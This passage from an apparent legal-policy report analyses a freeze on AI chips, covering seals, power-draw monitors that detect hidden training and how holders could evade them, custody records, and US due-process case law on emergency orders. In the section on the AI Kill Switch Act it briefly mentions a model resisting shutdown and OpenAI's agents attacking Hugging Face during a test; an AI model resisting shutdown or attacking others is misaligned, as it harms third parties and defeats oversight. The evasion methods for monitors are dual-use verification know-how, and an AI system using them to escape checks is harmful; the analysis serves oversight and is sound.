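The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries keep nuclear material in peaceful use, relies heavily on seals. Its traditional metal seal dates from the 1960s. An inspector threads a wire through the item and snaps a copper cap over the ends. The inside of the cap has a unique pattern of scratches, which the agency has photographed. On the next visit, the inspector cuts the wire and takes the seal to headquarters, where staff compare the scratches with the photograph. The IAEA has distributed and verified more than 15,000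 of these seals a year. A newer seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, lets inspectors check for tampering on the spot and needs no tools or batteries.

Fibre-optic seals use a bundle of light-carrying fibres instead of a wire. Closing the seal pushes a blade into the bundle and cuts some of the fibres, so light shone through the rest makes a pattern that is hard to copy. The inspector photographs the pattern and checks the seal against the photograph on the next visit. An electronic seal sends light through a fibre loop continuously and records when anything interrupts it.

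A metal seal shows that someone has opened it since the last visit but not when, and for chips the timing matters. If the Ohio company reconnected its servers an hour after the inspectors left, it could finish a prohibited training run in about two weeks, and a monthly check would find the broken seals too late. The agency could use cheap passive seals on the 100 server lids and electronic seals with alarms on the cabinets that hold the network switches.

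Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory examined 79 passive seals for *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* and defeated all of them with quick, low-tech methods. More expensive seals were not reliably better, though the researchers thought minor changes could greatly improve many of the seals. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, also found most seals highly vulnerable and said that better design and better use could both help. These findings are old and may not apply to the IAEA's latest seals, but an agency should still pay someone to attack its chosen seal on a real server before buying thousands.

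### Where the seals go

Chips sit inside the server, so the *chassis* needs a seal at every level of freeze. A broken seal across the lid or the removable chip tray would show that someone might have removed or swapped a chip. Sealing the *rack door* adds a useful second barrier, but many racks also have removable side panels that need seals. Technicians will open the doors often in a limited-use freeze, so door seals are better suited to a full shutdown.

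For a shutdown, the inspectors should also seal the power feed. A server that is switched off but plugged in usually still powers a small management computer, which someone can use to restart the server remotely. Unplugging the servers and sealing the circuit breaker in the off position prevent a remote restart and leave evidence of a manual one. The inspectors must first check that no cooling or fire equipment shares the circuit.

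In a limited-use freeze, the network ports matter most. Inspectors can plug and seal each server's high-speed ports, leaving open only the slow connection that serves users. Drive bays and USB ports also need seals.

The statute should make it an offence to break a seal without permission. Prosecutors could then bring a case without proving what the chips did afterwards, which may be impossible to reconstruct.

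A stronger enclosure could protect the data inside it as well as record a break-in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes enclosures that derive an encryption key from their own physical structure and delete it when they detect tampering. For AI chips, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a simpler tamper-evident enclosure that could be ready in one to three years. It also notes reports that some seals used under nuclear treaties had been compromised. Neither design would be ready for a 120-day freeze unless work on it began well before the treaty.

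### Watching a machine that is still running

Inspectors can easily check that a rack is powered down, because a meter on its power feed should read zero. If the servers are still running permitted models, inspectors have to work out what kind of computing is using the electricity.

The chip's software reports its power use, but the holder controls that software and could replay old readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead measured current with an external probe clamped around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, which is closely related to the H100. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including idling. Their classifier could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy from five seconds of current readings.

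They then disguised training in four ways. The classifier detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, even when its training data included no examples of the method. The fourth mixed small updates to part of a model with ordinary inference, and the classifier detected it only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

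Inspectors have an advantage under a limited-use freeze because they know what the servers are supposed to be running. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of an H200 doing permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

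The method fails if the holder corrupts the original recording. When Kimpson added 18 short samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every instance of one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors should therefore make the recording on the first visit, with the server running from their own drive. The experiment used one chip and a very small model, so the results may not apply to an eight-chip server running a commercial model.

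A power meter for the whole hall is cheaper than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this approach on simulated data. When many chips train together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small experiments, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing.

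In the simulation, the main training run used 90 per cent of the computing power behind the meter. One server training alone in the Ohio hall would use about 1 per cent, and the meter would probably not detect it. The meter is better at detecting that someone has reconnected the whole cluster.

Power readings are much less useful for measuring how much computing was done, since some operations use far less energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the limits from measurements on A100 chips. In the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, because the hidden work could use a faster number format. With the tightest extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work, this fell to 5.9 per cent. If that figure held for 800 H100s at peak 8-bit speed, about 9.7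 × 10²³ operations could go undetected over 120 days. This is just under the MIRI draft's limit for new models, but almost ten times its limit for further training of existing ones.

Cameras are the easiest tool to install. Scher and Thiergart note that data centres already have them, though inspectors would probably want to install their own and point them at the chips. They also suggest jointly monitoring every entrance, which they think is feasible in under two years. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and its newest model has a tamper-indicating case, a long-life battery and encrypted data. Cameras allegedly filmed the sticker swap in the Super Micro case, but footage helps inspectors only if someone outside the scheme watches it.

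Location-reporting firmware would have each chip answer a signal from a computer at a known position. Signals in fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip had gone abroad, but not that it had moved to a warehouse across town. The method also fails when the chip is off or disconnected.

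| Tool | What it can detect | Status in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive and electronic seals | Opened lids, doors and ports | In use for nuclear inspections | Testers have defeated many designs |
| Meter on a shut-down rack | Restarted servers | Available | Can't show that chips are missing |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Training disguised as permitted work | Tested on single chips | Corrupted reference recordings |
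| Meter for a whole hall | Large training runs | Meters available; detection tested in simulation | Small runs |
| Traffic counter on each server | Data above the agreed limit | Available | Data carried out on drives |
| Network tap with analysis | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Proposal | Encrypted traffic |
| Cameras | Access to servers and removal of chips | Available | Someone has to review the footage |
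| Location-reporting firmware | Chips moved a long way | Depends on the chip; proposed for treaties | Chips that are off or disconnected |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly think that states could eventually build several independent ways to check how AI chips are used, but that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attacks. Their methods are meant for thousands of chips running for months, and small violations could fall within the margin of error. They consider whistleblower programmes much closer to ready. For the Ohio hall, sealed ports, traffic counters and a phone number for technicians to report concerns would be a sensible start.

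### Records the holder must keep

The MIRI draft allows its technical agency to demand chain-of-custody records for transfers. A domestic order should go further and require the holder to keep a *custody log* listing every chip's serial number, rack position and responsible person. Each move needs a new entry with the time, reason and licence number.

The maintenance log should record the fault, the work done, the parts used and the numbers of any seals broken or fitted. Technicians will sometimes have to open a server at night, so the agency should leave a supply of numbered temporary seals. The technician would photograph the old seal, keep it, fit a temporary one and report the change within a day. Failed chips need a separate list and a locked cabinet, because they still count towards the total.

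The holder should also record who enters the hall and who connects to the servers. For entry to the hall, names and door times are enough. For network access, the log should include the account, the start and end times and the amount of data, but not the content. Inspectors can see that one account sent a hundred times its usual traffic without reading a hospital's scans.

An electronic log is easiest to check but also easy to rewrite. Each evening, the holder could send the agency a hash of that day's log, a short code calculated from the file. If anyone later changed an entry, the file would produce a different code, so the agency could detect the change without keeping a copy of the log.

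Records should be kept well beyond the freeze, since a missing chip may turn up years later. US export rules require exporters to keep records for five years, and the general deadline for seeking federal civil penalties is also five years. Five years would therefore be a reasonable minimum, counted from the day the agency removes or releases the chips. Camera footage takes up far more storage, so it could be kept for less time, perhaps until the inspectors have checked the next set of seals.

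Some of this information is valuable to competitors. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the contents of AI models, so a detailed power recording could be a trade secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that trusted computers could analyse such data on site, with limits on what leaves the building. In the Ohio hall, the equipment could send out an alarm without releasing the recording.

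Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. The statute should apply the same rule to foreign inspectors and contractors. Scher and colleagues also propose logging and restricting inspectors' access to training data, to protect medical, banking and commercial information.

### Common failures and their signs

Most discrepancies will probably have innocent causes, such as a typing error or a technician in a hurry. Inspectors need to notice when an innocent explanation doesn't fit the other records.

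| Problem | Signs | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped serial plates | Label has moved since the first photograph; two chips share a number; glue or heat marks | The number stored in the chip, and a timed calculation |
| Undeclared spares | A repaired server contains an unlisted chip; invoices show more chips than the declaration | Seller's records, warranty claims and storerooms |
| Seal broken "for maintenance" | No fault report before the break; no replaced part; repeated breaks at network ports | Door log, camera footage and power readings for that hour |
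| Working chips reported as failed | Failures rise sharply after the freeze; the holder can't produce the chips | Test the chips in the inspectors' own server |

A holder who wants to sell chips will be most tempted to report working ones as failed. If the Ohio company reported 24 failures in its first month after averaging two a month before the freeze, the inspectors should test all 24. Chips that can't finish the test stay in the cabinet, while any that pass go back on the working list and the company has to explain why it reported them as failed.

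### The right to enter

The Fourth Amendment protects business premises from unreasonable searches, so the inspectors need consent, a warrant or an exception to the warrant rule. Consent is simplest, and many companies would probably give it. But in a rented data hall, the landlord's consent probably wouldn't cover a tenant's locked cage.

If the holder refuses, the agency can ask a judge for an administrative warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace-safety inspectors need a warrant when a business turns them away, but that they can get one without suspecting a violation if they show that they chose the business under a general, neutral plan. A plan to visit every declared cluster above the treaty's threshold should meet that test. The warrant should name the cage as well as the building and expressly allow the inspectors to test servers, take photographs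 and leave seals and meters behind.

Inspectors could enter without a warrant under *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law that let them inspect such businesses for stolen cars. The Supreme Court upheld the search because owners in a closely regulated industry have less reason to expect privacy. It set three conditions: the government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to serve that interest, and the statute must limit the inspectors' discretion enough to take the place of a warrant.

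A chip statute could probably meet those conditions, but the industry might not qualify as closely regulated. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to the public. The government could answer that large AI clusters do pose such a risk, which is why the treaty exists. But data centres have no long history of close regulation, and a court may not accept that one new statute makes them a closely regulated industry.

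Relying on *Burger* would therefore be risky and would gain little, because a judge can issue a warrant without telling the holder, and inspectors could still arrive unannounced. The 1998 statute that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention also generally requires consent or a warrant.

*Patel* also affects demands for records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers for 90 days and show them to any police officer on request, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Supreme Court struck down the duty to hand over the registers on demand, by five votes to four, because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. No one disputed the duty to keep the registers.

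For chips, the agency could subpoena the custody log and give the holder two days to challenge the subpoena before an administrative judge. The holder might use those two days to alter the log. The Supreme Court has said that police who reasonably suspect such tampering may guard a register until the hearing. Inspectors could similarly protect the log by copying it onto a drive, sealing the drive in front of the holder and leaving it unread until the judge rules.

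## Notice, hearing and court review

Inspectors who want to read the Ohio company's custody log may have to wait for a judge's decision. The company may also want to contest the freeze itself. The Fifth Amendment gives it that right, as it would an individual, by forbidding the federal government to deprive anyone of property "without due process of law". In practice that means notice of what the government is doing and why, and a hearing, which can be anything from an exchange of letters to a trial.

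A freeze counts as a deprivation of property even though the chips stay with their owner. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), a man suing over an alleged assault got a court to attach the defendant's house, which made it hard to sell or mortgage. Although the defendant could still live there, the Supreme Court held that these limits were serious enough to require due process. An order not to sell or run 800 H100s would almost certainly be serious enough too. How much process a company can demand depends first on whether the government has frozen chips generally or singled out that company's chips.

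### General rules and individual orders

Two old disputes over property in Denver help show when the government must offer a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), a landowner complained that it had no chance to object before state officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40 per cent. The Supreme Court ruled against the landowner. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule covers more than a few people, they cannot all have a direct say in it, and are protected instead by their power over the people who make it.

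In *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the cost to the landowners beside it. The Supreme Court held that Denver could decide to pave the street without a hearing but had to hear the owners on what each of them should pay. Letting them file written complaints was not enough, because they were entitled to argue their case and offer evidence, however informally.

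A chip statute could divide its decisions in the same way. Congress could freeze every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents without hearing from each holder, and the Ohio company would have no right to a hearing on whether 16 is too low. But the company would need some chance to argue that the rule does not cover its cluster. If the agency ordered this company alone to shut down because an informant had accused it of secret training, *Londoner* would apply in full, because the order would rest on disputed facts about one holder.

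A general rule can also burden some holders much more than others. In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), a federal commission tried to relieve a shortage of freight cars by charging railways more for keeping other companies' cars. Two Florida railways said the charge was especially unfair to them and wanted an oral hearing. The Supreme Court refused, partly because the commission had made a rule for the future and had not singled out any railway. A freeze on all clusters would probably survive a similar challenge. A rule that applied only to sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents would cover few owners, and they could argue that the government had singled them out.

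### Weighing the three *Mathews* factors

For decisions about individuals, courts usually start from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when a state agency concluded, from a questionnaire and medical reports, that he had recovered. It told him its reasons and let him reply in writing before it stopped the payments. Eldridge argued that he should have had a full hearing first, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–2.

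The test from that case has three factors, which Constitutional Law Reporter quotes in full. A court considers the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure (along with the likely value of better safeguards), and the government's interest, including the burden of extra steps.

The *private interest* depends on the level of freeze. A transfer freeze may make the Ohio company miss a sale, whereas a full shutdown stops its income. Eldridge would have received all his missed payments if he had won later. The company could not recover four months of idle server time, though a statute could compensate it. But before Eldridge's case, the Supreme Court had required a full hearing before a temporary loss only for people on welfare, who had nothing else to live on. A large cloud company is far from that position. A start-up with 24 chips and one product might be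 closer, since a 120-day shutdown could put it out of business.

The *risk of a mistake* is fairly low when the only issue is whether a cluster is above the threshold. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, the Supreme Court thought Eldridge could contest his case on paper because it depended mostly on doctors' reports. Most disputes about a cluster would depend on invoices, serial numbers, floor plans and cable speeds. Suppose a start-up has only two eight-chip servers, too few for the order to cover, but an inspector also counts a third that left the building last month. A delivery note should settle the matter in a day.

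Written submissions work less well when the agency suspects cheating. An informant may have a grudge, and a power reading can look like training when the servers are doing something else. Kimpson's 8.8-hour experiment produced one false alarm. That is thin evidence for a rate, but at that rate one monitor would raise more than 300 false alarms in 120 days. An engineer from the company should have a chance to explain what the servers were doing before the agency shuts down a site over an alarm.

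The *government's interest* is strong, because a chip that disappears may be impossible to recover. Hearings before the freeze would also take too long. If 2,000 holders each wanted a half-day hearing and the agency had ten hearing officers, the hearings would take 100 working days, or 20 weeks, while the freeze itself would last only 17 weeks.

Together, the factors favour an immediate general freeze, with a quick written procedure for correcting mistakes and an oral hearing for any holder the agency accuses of wrongdoing. The factors are most evenly balanced when the freeze would fully shut down a site doing only permitted work.

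### Acting first and hearing later

The Supreme Court has often let officials seize or stop something before its owner is heard. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), federal officials had seized eleven shipments of a food supplement called Nutrilite. They alleged that a sales booklet made misleading claims about the supplement, not that it was harmful. The Court accepted that mistaken seizures could badly damage a business, but held that a later court hearing was enough.

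In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), officials in Puerto Rico had seized a yacht after finding marijuana on board. The leasing company that owned it knew nothing about the drugs and received no warning. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure because the yacht could have sailed away while the owner waited for a hearing. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Court repeated that a state may seize movable property immediately if someone could otherwise remove, destroy or hide it before a hearing. This principle is relevant to GPUs, which are much easier to hide than a yacht.

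*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) is the closest of these cases to a freeze on *use*. A federal statute let inspectors halt a coal mine immediately if it endangered the public or threatened serious environmental harm. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to answer within five days. A lower court thought that was too slow for a business losing money every day, but the Supreme Court upheld the system because operators had a prompt hearing and could go to court. Halt orders also expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine.

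Private creditors get less latitude to seize property before a hearing. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), a shop in Florida said that Margarita Fuentes had missed payments on a stove and a stereo. A court clerk signed a form, and a deputy sheriff took both the same day. The Supreme Court held that she should have had a hearing first. It allowed exceptions only if the seizure directly served an important public interest, there was a special need for speed, and a government official had found the seizure necessary under a narrowly drawn statute.

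A chip freeze would satisfy the public-interest condition if the treaty's reasoning is sound. The condition about officials would affect drafting. If a treaty partner or a rival company told the agency that the Ohio company was cheating, an American official would have to check the claim against the statute before issuing an individual order. The need for speed is harder to judge because of *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993). Police had found drugs in James Good's house in Hawaii, and he pleaded guilty. Four and a half years after the search, the federal government seized the house without warning him.

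The Supreme Court ruled for Good by five votes to four. A house can't be moved, and the government could have protected its interest with milder measures, such as filing a notice in the land records to discourage a sale or asking a court for an order against damaging the building. Chips are movable, so the ruling does not apply to them directly. But a judge could still ask whether a milder measure would have been enough, especially if the agency shuts down 800 chips when sealing their network ports would have stopped the training.

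### Whether a declaration removes the urgency

An owner's lawyer could make a good argument that the declaration leaves time for a hearing before the freeze. A company that has told the government where every chip is seems unlikely to be planning to hide them, and the agency has the serial numbers and can seal the hall. If the agency accepted the declaration in March and issued the freeze in June, it would struggle to explain why it could not have held a hearing in April, much as the government struggled to explain its delay in Good's case.

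The government has three replies. A declaration is weak evidence of good intentions when the holder faced prison for not filing it. After declaring, the holder also knows that removal is coming and is more tempted to sell. Finally, delay matters even if the chips never move, because 800 H100s could almost complete a prohibited training run in a two-week notice period and could reach the lower limit for further training of an existing model in about 35 hours.

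The government's replies justify stopping transfers and training immediately. They do much less to justify switching off a hospital's software in the same hall, because that software would not produce a dangerous model or help anyone smuggle chips. A statute would therefore be safer if it imposed the limited-use freeze at once but gave the holder a hearing before a full shutdown, unless the holder missed the deadline for disconnecting the servers or inspectors found signs of training. The statute should also start the freeze no later than the declaration, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, so that the agency never has to explain a gap between the two.

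### How soon the hearing must come

A hearing that follows the freeze must still come soon enough to be useful. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), federal regulators had suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him. The law gave them 30 days to hold a hearing once he asked for one and another 60 days to decide. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld this timetable. It considered the harm that delay would cause, the government's reason for it and the chance that the suspension was a mistake. The indictment lowered the chance of a mistake because an independent body had already found probable cause.

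Nobody would have indicted the Ohio company. Its own declaration gives some assurance that the freeze is correct, but only about the number and location of the chips. If the agency accused the company of secret training, no independent body would have checked the accusation. A 90-day procedure would also use up three-quarters of a 120-day order.

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a racehorse trainer whom New York suspended for 15 days after a horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted the suspension without a prior hearing, but objected that the law did not guarantee a prompt one afterwards, so the trainer could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it. A short standstill order on chips would have the same defect if it could expire before an appeal was decided.

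*Culley* is more favourable to the government. Halima Culley and Lena Sutton each lent a car to someone whom Alabama police then arrested for drug offences. The state seized the cars and began forfeiture cases within two weeks, but Sutton waited about 15 months to get hers back and Culley about 20. They argued that they should have had an early hearing on whether the police could keep the cars in the meantime. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a timely forfeiture hearing was enough.

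Courts decide whether a forfeiture hearing is timely by considering the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner asked for a hearing, and whether the delay harmed the owner's case. Both women had been slow to press their claims, and the lower courts counted that against them. The Ohio company should therefore ask for a hearing in writing on the first day, even if it expects to lose.

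Government lawyers could cite *Culley* to argue that a chip holder needs no early hearing either, but Alabama's car owners were already due a hearing on the forfeiture itself. A standstill order leads to removal or release, and neither needs a court case unless the statute creates one. The hearing on the freeze might therefore be the only one the company gets, which makes it more comparable to the forfeiture hearing in *Culley* than to the extra hearing the owners wanted. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the majority's ruling "sweeps far more broadly than the narrow question presented", according to *Culley v. Marshall* by the Constitutional Accountability Center, which had filed a brief in the case.

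### *Ralls* and the evidence behind an order

The American case most like a chip standstill involved wind turbines. Ralls was a Delaware company whose two Chinese owners were also principals of a Chinese manufacturer. In March 2012, Ralls bought four small companies that planned to build wind farms in north-central Oregon, near a Navy training site. It did not first seek approval from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks.

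CFIUS issued an interim order on July 25 requiring Ralls to stop building, remove the equipment it had stored and stay away from the sites. A week later CFIUS tightened the order, barring Ralls from selling the companies or their assets until it had cleared the sites, including the concrete foundations, told CFIUS about the sale and given it ten business days to object. Like a strict chip standstill, the order restricted access, use and sale but left Ralls as the owner.

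Ralls sued on September 12. On September 28, President Obama ordered it to clear the sites within 14 days and sell the four companies within 90. Before the order, Ralls had presented its case to CFIUS and answered questions, but the government had never shown it the evidence that the wind farms were a threat.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case in 2013. It held that there was nothing left to decide about the interim order because the president's order had replaced it. It also found that Ralls had no protected property interest because it had bought the windfarms knowing the president might undo the deal. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed the decision in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2014).

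The appeals court held that Ralls owned the companies under state law and had not given up its rights by skipping the approval process. The federal government could not avoid due process by announcing that it might take property away later. By the same reasoning, someone who bought chips after the government had signed a treaty would know that a freeze was coming, and might deserve less sympathy over a lost investment, but would probably keep the right to notice and a hearing.

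The court held that Ralls should have had access to the unclassified material on which the president relied, and a chance to respond to it before he acted. Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014) summarises the court's instructions to the trial judge. The government could keep classified evidence secret, and the court would not review the president's judgement that the windfarms were a threat. The court also left open whether executive privilege might protect some of the unclassified material, a point JD Supra's *Ralls Case* covers. The parties settled in 2015.

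The court also revived the challenge to the interim order, which had lasted only 65 days. CFIUS could issue another one the next time Ralls bought something, and courts can hear such a case after the order has ended because short orders would otherwise expire before a lawsuit could finish. A 120-day chip freeze would normally expire before an appeals court ruled on it. The ruling would come too late to restore the four months the Ohio company lost, but this holding would keep the government from avoiding review by letting each order lapse.

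For a general freeze, the company already has most of the evidence because it wrote the declaration. *Ralls* matters more when the agency acts on other evidence, such as a satellite image, a tip from another country or a power reading. Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. If the agency sent the Ohio company an equally unexplained order to shut down its chips, a court following *Ralls* would probably require the agency to hand over the unclassified part of its file. *Ralls* called for that disclosure before the president's final order, so an agency that wanted to delay it until after a shutdown would have to show urgency.

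### Freezes as Fourth Amendment seizures

Owners may also have an argument under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. Officials generally need a warrant from a judge to seize property. The Supreme Court defined a seizure in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of their property. Courts disagree about whether an order that freezes assets without taking them away meets that definition.

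*KindHearts v. Geithner* (2009) is the main decision in owners' favor. Treasury froze all of an Ohio charity's assets while it investigated, and KindHearts could not use its money without permission. Three and a half years later, the investigation was still open. Judge James Carr ruled that the freeze was a seizure and that Treasury should have obtained a warrant based on probable cause. He also found that Treasury had violated due process by failing to explain the accusations properly or give the charity a meaningful chance to answer them.

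The ruling did not release the money. In a second decision in 2010, Carr let the government try to show that it had probable cause when it froze the money. He also told the government to explain its case to the charity more fully, through an unclassified summary or a lawyer with security clearance. The two sides later settled, and the charity gave its remaining funds to other organisations and closed.

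The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, reached a similar result in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2012). Treasury had frozen the assets of an Oregon charity in 2004 and later listed it as a supporter of terrorism. The court held that Treasury had needed a warrant. It accepted that money can leave the country quickly, but thought warrants would add little burden because few of the groups on the list were in the United States.

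The court also found a due-process violation. For months Treasury had told the charity only one of its three reasons for acting, and it had not offered a summary of the classified evidence or let a lawyer with security clearance see it. But the judges concluded that better procedure would not have changed the outcome, so the listing stood. Similarly, a chip owner could prove that the procedure was flawed and still not get the freeze lifted.

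These decisions have limited reach. *KindHearts* came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other judges, even in Ohio, and trial judges in Washington had earlier ruled that a blocking order is not a seizure. Both charities also lost the use of nearly everything they owned, whereas a chip owner under a transfer freeze keeps the chips and can run them, which looks more like regulation than seizure. A full shutdown with seals on the circuit breakers is much closer to what happened to KindHearts.

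The agency should ask the judge to authorise the seals in the same warrant that inspectors may need for entry. This kind of inspection warrant does not require suspicion of a violation, but courts developed that lower standard for inspections and may not accept it for a four-month shutdown. If the agency wants to shut down one company because it suspects cheating, it should ask a judge for a warrant based on probable cause. If it can't wait, it should issue the order and go to the judge the next day.

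### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) shows how lawmakers might write an appeal procedure for emergency orders to AI companies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in Congress on July 23. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors complain that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models in June. Their bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a power designed for the purpose.

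The bill covers models, so it would not freeze the Ohio company's chips. It applies to models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. If the department found a serious incident had occurred, such as a model resisting shutdown, it could order the company to restrict the model or switch it off. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

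Under a print of the bill dated July 13, the company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider the order, and must obey it in the meantime. The department then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The department could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order, but only after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

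Requiring a company to obey the order before it gets a hearing is probably constitutional in an emergency, since the Supreme Court allowed the same for coal mines in *Hodel*. The bill's five-day deadline also matches the one in that case. But mine operators got an answer to their requests for relief, and an order halting mining expired after 30 days unless a public hearing was held. Under the bill, the department could ignore a company's request and leave the order in force.

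The 48-hour window looks too short for some disputes. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began inside a test, and the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. A company in OpenAI's position could reasonably argue that the exclusion applied, but it would have only two days to reconstruct what its agents had done. It might also have to guess the department's reasons, because the bill requires a report to Congress explaining the order but does not require the department to give the company its reasons or evidence.

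That omission would also make review in the D.C. Circuit harder. An appeals court normally reviews the agency's record without hearing witnesses, and judges the decision by the reasons the agency gave. After an unexplained refusal, that record might contain little. Since *Ralls* binds the D.C. Circuit, its judges would probably require the department to disclose its unclassified evidence anyway. Putting that duty in the statute would be better than making a company spend weeks of a shutdown litigating it.

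The company could ask the court to suspend the order during the case. It would usually have to show that it was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm, and the court would also weigh the public interest. The D.C. Circuit has long held that losing money is not irreparable harm unless the loss threatens the survival of the business. A large AI company would find irreparable harm hard to show, and so would the Ohio company if it could claim compensation later.

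A company could instead refuse to obey and defend itself at the penalty hearing. It has 60 days to go to court, and if it disobeyed the order for that long, it could owe $1.2 billion. Courts worry about fines so large that nobody dares to test an order. In *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), the D.C. Circuit upheld a system of environmental clean-up orders with daily fines, largely because a judge decided whether a company owed anything and could excuse one that had good reason to refuse. Under the bill, the department must consider good faith when it sets a fine, but the department itself decides whether to impose one.

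The bill's most serious weakness is that it sets no end date for an order. A company that fixes its model after the 60-day deadline for going to court might have no clear way to get the order lifted except by asking the department that issued it.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants it to pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. House Democrats, who will control the House in the new Congress, elected him chair of their caucus on November 18, so he would be well placed to reintroduce the bill if it fails.

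### A checklist for a chip freeze

A standstill statute could borrow the five-day deadline for an answer from *Hodel* and the bill, and add what the bill omits. The deadlines below are suggestions for a 120-day order, and some exceed the constitutional minimum.

1. *Written reasons.* Every holder should receive the order in writing, with the rule that covers the cluster, the number of chips the agency has counted and the level of freeze. An individual order should also describe what the agency thinks the holder did and explain why a milder measure would not work.
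2. *Evidence summary.* The agency should hand over its unclassified evidence within three days of an individual order. If it relies on classified material, it should provide a summary or let a lawyer with security clearance read the file.
3. *Deadline for a hearing.* A holder who says that the order doesn't cover its cluster should get a written decision within five days. If it still disagrees, the agency should hold a hearing within 14 days of a request and decide within another seven. A company that the agency has shut down on suspicion should get its hearing within five days. If the agency misses a deadline, the chips should stay frozen but the holder should be able to go straight to a federal district court, where a judge can hear witnesses.
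4. *Independent decision-maker.* Due process does not always require a judge at this stage, since agencies may both investigate and decide cases. But the hearing officer should not have worked on the order or report to the person who signed it. When many holders raise the same question, such as how to count tenants in a shared hall, one officer can decide it for all of them.
5. *Burden of proof.* The agency should have to show that the cluster is probably above the threshold, which the declaration will usually prove. It should also have to prove any accusation of cheating. A broken seal would be strong evidence, whereas a single unusual power reading would not.
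6. *Licence requests.* A holder who wants an exception should have to show why it needs one. The agency should answer within two days if a hospital or another critical service depends on the chips, and within ten days otherwise. A refusal should come with reasons, and the holder should be able to appeal it at the same hearing as the freeze.
7. *Periodic review.* The agency should check every 30 days whether it can move the holder to a milder level of freeze. If it wants to renew the order, it should tell the holder by Day 90 and hold a hearing before Day 120. By then inspectors will have had the chips under seal for months, so the agency can no longer say that it had no time to hear the owner first.

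## Whether a freeze is a taking, compared with removal

The Ohio company can get a mistaken standstill order corrected at a hearing. Even if the order is correct, the company may still want the government to pay for its lost business. The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, so to be paid under it, the company would have to show that freezing its chips counts as taking them.

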